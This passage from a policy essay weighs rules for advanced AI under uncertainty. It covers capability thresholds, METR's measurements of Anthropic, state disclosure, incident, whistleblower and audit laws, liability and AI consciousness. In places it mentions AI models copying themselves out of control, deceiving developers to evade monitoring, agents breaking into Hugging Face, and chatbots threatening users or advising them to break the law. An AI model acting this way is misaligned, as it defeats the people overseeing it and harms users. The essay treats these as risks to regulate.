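| High score | 30% | 5% | 25.5 | 6.25 |
| Low score | 10% | 35% | 18.5 | 13.75 |

Minimax regret favours the low threshold, even though it gives a false alarm more than a third of the time. The floor of −40 also favours it, because the rule's average value in the dangerous world is −38.5 with the low threshold and −45.5 with the high one. Someone who maximises expected value would choose the low threshold only if the chance of danger were above about 52 percent, so at Turner's one in three they would choose the high one. Two engineers who agree completely about the test's accuracy could still disagree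 about where to set the threshold.

These averages also treat the trigger's reliability as a known frequency. If people dispute whether the test works, "models are dangerous and the trigger fails" should be listed as a separate state of the world. The trigger rule's regret in that state is 50, and minimax regret then selects licensing. The case for a trigger therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can measure what AI systems do.

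### Thresholds in AI companies' own policies

Mengesha describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability levels at which their own models need stronger safeguards, and have named bodies to make the decision. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were already in place.

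The policy now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), works differently. Anthropic considers its threshold for AI that automates AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. "Dramatically" means that the company will "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81, because it contains two normal years of growth.

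Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken the previous wording of that definition to mean either a doubling in the pace of progress or a doubling in researchers' productivity. These differ because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In a statute, such an ambiguity could have led to years of litigation.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic reported in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. The October version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. By 2 November the filing added that this had already happened. The final version based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had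 published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about the direction of research.

One good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them will always respond late. In the invented example, the trigger rule is worth −35 in the dangerous world instead of −20 because licensing starts late. Suppose acting on forecasts raised the −35 to −28. At a one-in-three chance of danger, this would be worth doing as long as it raised the false-alarm rate by less than 14 percentage points.

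However, outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The deficit law shows how forecasts can drift towards whatever suits the forecaster. Anthropic's incentives were mixed, though. Fast progress may attract investors, but the finding also triggered safety duties under its own policy, and securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about risks. A legislature could create a similar incentive by requiring a senior officer to sign the forecast and penalising misleading ones.

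### When the measurement itself is uncertain

METR, the outside evaluator, had looked at the same question a few days earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that its researchers thought much of the speed-up came from AI itself. METR's analysis covered about 11 weeks and relied on data that Anthropic supplied and interviews with staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

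The company also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say that there were redactions. This arrangement is much better than no outside measurement, and competitors might well have exploited the details. But someone who doubts the conclusions can't examine the redacted evidence, as a court reviewing a statutory trigger would probably want to.

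Even people who saw the evidence couldn't clearly tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the unredacted version of the same report that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner, and thought the public version understated it. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. If licensing began at exactly 2, a company would have a strong reason to dispute a difference as small as 0.03.

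The problem is getting worse. In November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR rates models partly by the length of the tasks they can complete, and some important tasks are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

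A trigger based on coding scores would therefore capture what models do best and miss the judgment that running a research programme also requires. It could take effect too early if a lack of judgment turns out to hold automated research back. Researchers could add harder, more open-ended tasks to correct for this, but the scores would then depend more on human opinion and be easier for a company to dispute. Anthropic had already run into this problem in February, when it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of its research threshold was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to write a risk report for every later model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A legislature could likewise make the light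 duties permanent, so that only the burdensome ones depend on a disputed measurement.

### What happens after the threshold

Anthropic's listed responses to this threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them on its own, arguing that if a cautious developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy's table of thresholds and responses has no entry for lifting a response once its threshold has been met.

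Some of the listed work began before the threshold was met. One response is to build an internal team or system that is better at finding ways around the company's safeguards than the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a version of that goal, limited to safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as complete on 6 October. Early preparation reduces the harm from a late trigger. A statute could require it by making developers draw up their licence applications while only disclosure requirements are in force.

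On 30 November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) covers a second step, a delay that *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) puts at six weeks or more, from November to January. Neither step is among the responses listed for the research threshold, and the policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit. The most costly precautions were therefore discretionary, which supports leaving room for judgment. But nobody outside the company could have relied on them in advance, and nobody can hold the company to them.

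In the essay that announced both steps, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed principles for AI legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of them is a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Enforcing it requires an agreed way to measure speed, and the argument over 1.97 suggests that agreement would be hard to reach.

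A company can also change a threshold, or the response tied to it, as it approaches that threshold. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its security standard for more dangerous models, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered all sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who feels misled, but it also means the policy never offered the assurance of a statute, whose triggers a legislature can repeal only in public and by a vote.

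### Filing the plans in advance

Mengesha is mainly concerned with how everyone else responds when a company's trigger is met. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control without being able to improve itself, and existing company policies have no agreed response to such an ambiguous case. In a crisis, companies, cloud providers and government agencies would have to react without knowing each other's plans. Experiments with climate games show that uncertainty can stop even willing players from cooperating. Players have to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe, and cooperation collapses when they are unsure how much is enough.

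As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and test them in exercises. The plans could stay confidential while the scenarios were widely available.

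Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. The proposal therefore includes rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing resources or government contracts, and bonds that a company forfeits if it ignores its own trigger. The bonds would have to be large. If acting on a trigger would cost a developer $500 million and the authority could prove a breach only half the time, ignoring the trigger would be cheaper on average with any bond below $1 billion.

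Bonds also encourage gaming, because the company writes its own trigger. The safest way to keep the money is to file a threshold it never expects to reach, or one so vague that nobody can prove it was met. The panel could mark down such plans, but its members would face the same measurement problems as METR, and companies might try to influence which scenarios the panel chooses. Mengesha lists this kind of capture among the registry's risks, along with people mistaking a filed plan for real preparation.

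Mengesha answers critics who want enforcement first by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, since institutions need time to learn. A basic version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. The argument is convincing as long as the filings don't replace binding rules. If a legislature delayed licensing because the registry seemed sufficient, the imperfect system could leave people less safe than having none.

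Relaxed thresholds are harder to handle. Anthropic has proposed that a developer could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes the same capability threshold without them. Mengesha considers this transparent and conditional, as a good trigger should be, but points out that it loosens a commitment without helping anyone respond to harm. The proposal has some logic, because one company's safeguards protect people less when another company already sells the same dangerous capability. But if every developer files such a clause, a single careless release could let all of them drop their safeguards in turn. A registry wouldn't prevent that, though officials who compare the filings could anticipate it and require at least some of the safeguards by law.

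## Rules that help whether or not advanced models are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, but they don't want policy to depend on that forecast. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a policy should at least do no harm if its assumptions are wrong, including one based on their own forecast.

Besides the lack of past cases, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on the probability of catastrophe because people who agreed on a probability could still disagree about the stakes. Some consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent every later life. Licences also restrict people's freedom, and nobody knows how to quantify a restriction that many citizens could reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains part of the opposition to Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor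 vetoed in 2024. Some opponents were companies protecting their own interests, but many scholars objected because the case for the bill depended on premises they didn't share.

### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Precaution restricts a technology before it does harm, while much of the work of building resilience goes into protecting in advance whatever the technology might harm. For example, a government worried about AI-designed germs can tighten control of dangerous materials and equipment, which protects people from bioterrorists whether or not they use AI.

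They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity, through research on AI risks, transparency requirements, technical experts in government and international cooperation
- direct protections, such as early warning systems, accident reports, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers
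- spreading AI and the control of it, through competition, open release of models, wide access for defenders, and several regulators instead of one

They call the first three groups "no regret". By climate planners' stricter definitions, the label fits some of these measures much better than others. Supporting newspapers or displaced workers costs public money, and people who doubt the benefits will regret spending it.

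The fourth group doesn't get the label, because its measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course. That advice suits adding a second regulator, which a government can later abolish, better than releasing a downloadable model, which a government can't recall once thousands of people have copies.

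### What two rival camps agreed on

In April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Three months later, Kapoor attended a workshop with one of the *AI 2027* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which both camps revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

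Both camps want developers to disclose their safety measures, outside auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They want governments to build technical expertise and to watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI progress. They agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give current systems autonomous control of critical infrastructure. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

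Some forecasts that both camps shared have already failed. They expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, in some cases with very little human guidance. Both camps also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically, until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year before.

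Most of the recommendations don't depend on those forecasts. Disclosure, audits and expertise are useful at any speed of progress, and the case for watching for secret acceleration is now stronger. Keeping AI out of critical systems still makes sense as a precaution, but it means giving up more as AI becomes more useful. The case for generally supporting the spread of AI through the economy has weakened, because both camps had pictured AI as mostly a tool that couldn't work alone for long. Their agreement on controlling misaligned systems was also limited from the start, because Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors expect every control method except alignment to fail as systems become superhuman.

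Agreement between two camps is a useful test of a rule, but the choice of camps matters. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, looked for policies acceptable both to people who fear extinction and to people who focus on present harms such as surveillance. They too listed public expertise, audits, incident tracking and disclosure, and they added clear liability, which the later statement leaves out. All these people want some regulation, whereas the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put New York's frontier safety law on its list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

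### Transparency duties

California, New York and Illinois have enacted much of this common ground. New York's bill differed markedly from California's until an amendment signed in March 2026 brought them into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Illinois bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A presidential order of December 2025 led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back AI legislation, but according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, it didn't stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

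| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Registration and fees for large developers | Not in Senate Bill 53 | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Not in Senate Bill 53 | No | From 2028 |

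The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do if it could. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by evading control. Before or when they release a new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.

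If models are dangerous, these documents let outsiders spot a missing safeguard and compare one company with another. They also make it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly, because a large developer that makes a material change must now publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic made such a change in 2025, when it narrowed its security standard. The summaries of risks from internal use go confidentially to the state's emergency services office. They cover the period before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

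Even if models are harmless, customers learn what a model is for and how its developer tested it. The developer pays for staff time and reveals some of its methods to competitors, although it may redact trade secrets if it describes what it removed and why. The main developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so their extra cost is probably modest. That makes the duty low-regret, like the disclosure rule in the invented example.

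However, the law doesn't specify how strict a framework must be, so a company that promises a lot is more exposed to fines than one with a vague framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large and a smaller share for the leading companies. The duty's effect therefore depends heavily on journalists, customers and employees reading what companies publish and reacting to it.

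### Incident reporting

Aviation regulators learn from accidents because airlines have to report them. AI incident reporting has mostly relied on volunteers, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it includes only the failures that journalists covered. Legally requiring developers to report failures can reveal ones that only they know about.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours from when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The 12-day difference could matter a great deal if a model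 is spreading or someone is about to use a weapon, though all three states require a warning within 24 hours when a developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If advanced models are not dangerous, the shorter deadline mostly leads to hurried first reports, which developers may amend later.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. California and Illinois use the same four categories. The first three are death or injury caused by stealing or tampering with a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely.

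The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified. It did limited damage, so the first three categories don't seem to apply, and the fourth would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the episode showed about catastrophic risk. Yet regulators could learn most from this kind of near miss. Legislators could add a category for serious near misses and keep the reports confidential. Developers would have more paperwork even if advanced models proved harmless, but if the models were dangerous, officials wouldn't have to wait for someone to get hurt.

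All three states exempt even the existing reports from public records requests. New York must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2028, and Illinois from 2029. Confidentiality encourages candour, but it will leave independent researchers with little to study for some time.

### Whistleblower protection

A reporting duty fails if managers decide that nothing reportable happened, so whistleblower rules let people who know otherwise report it themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids developers from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities, or certain colleagues, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share reports every quarter with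 officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

Protecting employees who report dangers adds very little work if models are harmless. The company maintains a reporting channel that few people use, and officials look into some false alarms. If models are dangerous, employees may be the only people who see a warning sign in time. The protection does not by itself stop a release, though, because someone with authority still has to act on the report.

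The weak point is narrow coverage. Illinois defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem while working on something else has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Extending the protection to all staff and contractors would add little burden whether or not advanced models are dangerous, since anyone reporting would still need reasonable cause to believe there is a danger.

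### Outside audits

Disclosure rules let companies describe their own conduct, so the two camps also wanted independent auditors. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois is the first state to require annual audits. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, New York and California together account for about 40 percent of the US AI market. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor who has no financial interest in the company, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of the company's published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

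The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's framework and disclosure rules, including whether it has kept the promises in its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. This is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe, so a company could pass every audit by following a weak framework. If advanced models are dangerous, audits would reveal when a company broke its promises but might not reveal that the promises were inadequate.

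If advanced models are not dangerous, audits burden a company more than the other duties in this group. The company pays for the auditors, spends staff time answering them, and shows them its secrets, although it may ban copying and require them to work on its premises. It gets some benefit, because customers have more reason to believe a claim that an outsider has checked.

Whether or not advanced models are dangerous, audits do little good if the auditors are incompetent or afraid to lose a client. Arnold and Toner suggested a public body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of listed US companies. California moved in this direction in 2026 with two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised auditing framework that includes independent verification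 organisations, and counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. The governor's office called them the country's first standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. California's standards for supplying audits complement Illinois's approach, which creates demand for them.

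### Expertise in government

Governments need staff to read these reports. New York's law creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which registers developers, charges them fees, issues regulations and publishes yearly reports on risk. Illinois divides the cost of running its scheme among large developers. Arnold and Toner note that federal agencies are often short of money and staff who understand AI, and they recommend higher salaries and faster hiring.

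Government expertise comes closest of these measures to being strictly "no regret", because governments buy and use AI themselves. New York City, for example, deployed a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Staff who could have tested it properly would have been worth paying for even if no model could cause a catastrophe. If some models can, the same staff could judge whether an alarming test result is real, and talk legislators out of a burdensome rule if it isn't.

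The office has to pay salaries, and its officials may grow too close to the companies they oversee. Charging developers fees makes them pay for the salaries, but it also makes the office somewhat dependent on the industry it regulates. Funding is also not guaranteed. Senate Bill 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster for research, but only if a later budget pays for it.

### Rules whose main product is evidence

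All five measures produce information that later decisions need. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass such rules now. The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Labels are more useful when evidence is weak, even though weak evidence can justify postponing a ban.

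Good evidence about the dangers of advanced models probably won't appear without rules, because companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court. A duty to record dangers removes the advantage of not knowing about them. If courts can also compare developers' records, each developer has a reason to look at least as careful as its competitors.

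Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals. The first is a government institute that studies AI risks. Most of the others require documents from developers:

- registration of models, basic information about them, and records of computing power
- internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, and reports on how people use the models after release
- descriptions of security measures and shutdown procedures

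The rest are public access to redacted documents, comparison of documents in court, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, and incident reports. A legislator can support any of them without believing that models are dangerous.

When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had met nine of the goals fully and five partly. Britain and the United States had met only the first, though the United States had proposals for two more. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none let courts compare developers' documents. The three American state laws have since filled many of the gaps for the largest developers, including whistleblower protection, incident reports and, in Illinois, a form of outside audit. The California and Illinois laws don't require developers' frameworks to cover shutdown procedures.

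One objection is that these rules are too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already publicly committed to even the potentially most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments, and that a company wrongly caught by a registration threshold only has to do some extra paperwork. Another objection is that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. They respond that this would happen because the evidence persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

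That answer assumes that the evidence persuades people of the truth. In the invented example, suppose disclosure produces evidence that could lead a later legislature to adopt licensing. Adopting it raises the payoff by 35 if models are dangerous, from −70 to −35, and lowers it by 28 if they are harmless. A legislator who puts the chance of danger at one in three can expect to gain from the evidence if it is more than 1.6 times as likely to lead to licensing when models are dangerous as when they are harmless. At one in 16, where disclosure is only just worth having, it must be more than 12 times as likely. Someone who thinks danger is unlikely therefore has a fair reason to worry about vague or sensational evidence, which is an argument for asking developers for specific measurements. The two camps behind the *Asterisk* statement have been working together on measures that would show which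 of their forecasts is coming true.

### Liability that grows with the danger

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AI doom is less likely than many of his critics do, but he doesn't want policy to depend on his estimate or anyone else's. In *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias, he proposes a rule whose cost rises with the danger. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone.

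No court could award damages after that. Hanson's idea is that such a specific disaster should have many near misses, in which, for instance, a system tries to hide its plans and fails. Making near misses expensive would give companies a reason to stay well away from the disaster itself. The damages D would be:

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators choose M, which is above 0, and F, which is above 1. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

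- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose that M is $1 million, F is 2 and the harm is $10 million. The company owes $11 million if none of the conditions are met, $88 million if three are, and about $2.8 billion if all eight are. Because of M, a close call that does almost no harm would still cost the company $256 million if all eight conditions were met.

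Liability would be strict, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because courts can't easily say how much care is enough. Companies would also need insurance, so they couldn't escape a large award by going bankrupt. People who fear foom would get a strong deterrent, and anyone who thinks it's impossible should expect the highest multipliers never to apply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in foom, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

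The scheme's cost if advanced models are harmless has probably risen since Hanson wrote, because many ordinary AI products are now agents that can do a wide range of tasks. If both traits contribute to a routine accident, the company owes four times the basic amount when F is 2. A legislature could avoid this by dropping those two conditions or starting to count at three. Deception and changed values are also hard to prove, and the scheme gives companies a strong reason to conceal near misses, so it needs incident reports and whistleblowers to work.

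It protects people least if disaster comes without near misses, or if a company believes it must win a race or go out of business. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that insurers might also be unable to pay after a very large disaster.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, takes the opposite approach. It would free developers from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. That trade is attractive to developers if models are harmless, but if models are dangerous, it would weaken the incentive to be careful and require only published documents in return. Illinois later passed a separate law that leaves existing legal remedies in place.

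### Where robustness runs out

The measures so far do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. That isn't true of Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group, or of the restrictions they oppose. They call these restrictions nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. The table gives each side's reasons.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If models could cause a catastrophe |
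|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release, which lets anyone download and modify a model | More competition, more safety research and better tools for defenders | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |
| Licensing | Delays useful products and favours a few large companies | Stops some dangerous releases, if officials recognise them |
| Limits on proliferation, such as export controls | Cut off useful access and leave many products dependent on one model | Leave fewer developers to watch, until a leak or cheaper training defeats the limits |

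No wording removes these conflicts, because the same feature helps in one case and does damage in the other. Drafters can only reduce the stakes. For example, they could require developers to sell access to a model for some months before releasing it openly. If models are harmless, researchers and competitors wait a few months. If they are dangerous, defenders get that time to repair their systems, and the developer may discover a problem while it can still withdraw the model. But one country's law wouldn't delay models that foreign developers release.

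### Early restrictions or ordinary policymaking

Tokson (2024) argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason to regulate early. Tokson, a law professor, was answering an earlier version of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against risk probabilities. Governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact figures. Where a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson also thinks it is far too strong to say that a state shouldn't restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject, since that principle would invalidate a large share of existing law.

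Tokson argues that estimates of extinction risk have some basis. An expert can break the scenario into parts and look for a precedent for each. For example, AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goals, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. The expert then estimates the probability of each part and multiplies these probabilities together.

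This makes the reasoning easier to inspect but doesn't make the answer much more precise. If reasonable estimates for each of three parts run from 10 to 80 percent, the product runs from 0.1 to about 51 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that estimates differ by orders of magnitude still applies. So does Tokson's main point, because a range that includes 51 percent doesn't support doing nothing.

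Maximin is a weaker basis for Tokson's conclusion. He applies it only when the risk is "nontrivial", so he needs at least a rough probability. Maximin also favours whichever rule has the best worst case, yet he praises Senate Bill 1047, which he describes as a small step. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) has a similar gap. It argues that the precautionary principle and the human right to life oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even without scientific certainty. If that is right, states have to do something, but a legislature can't work out from the obligation alone whether to choose audits or licences.

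In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, after the journalist Derek Thompson had written that AI is abnormal enough to justify "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Licensing enacted by a legislature would meet the first two conditions. The state disclosure laws impose much lighter burdens and passed by ordinary votes, so they rank low on this scale.

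On practical grounds, they argue that restrictions on AI would need constant tightening. Nuclear nonproliferation works, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to control open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters to say where the restrictions would stop.

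Kapoor and Narayanan also point to the 1990s, when US officials limited exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. When worms spread across the early internet, people responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for finding flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage.

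A few months' delay may be more useful than they suggest. They accept that tests before release can give defenders time to prepare, and if AI is now improving twice as fast as before, a three-month lead covers as much progress as six months used to. The delay helps only if defenders use it, so restrictions and resilience may work better together than separately.

Kapoor and Narayanan also write that resilience, unlike restrictions, imposes no costs on AI companies. That is true of protecting hospitals and power grids, but their 2025 list of resilience measures included transparency requirements, which developers pay for. Resilience also depends on many agencies doing competent work. By their account, the US government has invested little in it and, when they wrote, had taken no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, where the two camps agree. A federal bill from Obernolte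 and Trahan would build on the state laws, but it is still a draft.

The two sides disagree most about what a restriction would do if advanced models are dangerous. Tokson assumes that early regulation improves the worst case. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nonproliferation could worsen it, because a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be unprepared when a leak or a cheaper training method made it common. If they are right, even maximin does not support that kind of restriction. Legislators could look for evidence on narrower questions, such as how long a restriction delays the spread of a given ability and whether defenders repair their systems in that time.

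## Rules for AI systems that may or may not be conscious

A government can gradually learn from accidents and near misses how dangerous AI is, but not whether it is conscious. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) describes two possible mistakes. People could treat sentient systems as mere tools and, because companies run so many copies, cause suffering on an industrial scale. Or they could protect systems that feel nothing, spending money that could have helped people or animals and holding back technology that would have benefited both.

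Experts disagree about how likely sentient AI is and whether it already exists. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers and members of the US public gave median estimates of 25 to 30 percent for the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues compared AI systems with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for consciousness under any of them. In 2024 Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued that some AI agents may already be conscious if global workspace theory is right. According to that theory, consciousness arises when specialised processes share information through a common channel.

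### Low-cost precautions

The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends taking precautions once the chance that a system is sentient would be "irresponsible to ignore". Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that people have an obligation to take AI welfare seriously despite the uncertainty. On this approach, the precautions should cost relatively little, so that a system that can suffer gets some protection, though perhaps much less than it deserves, and the owner loses only a little money if the system feels nothing.

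McClelland objects that nobody can estimate the chance of sentience well enough to know when it passes the threshold. Researchers disagree about which features indicate consciousness, how much weight each deserves, and whether the same features count as evidence in a machine. McClelland doesn't expect better tests to settle this, because nobody can explain why any physical process produces experience, which philosophers call the hard problem.

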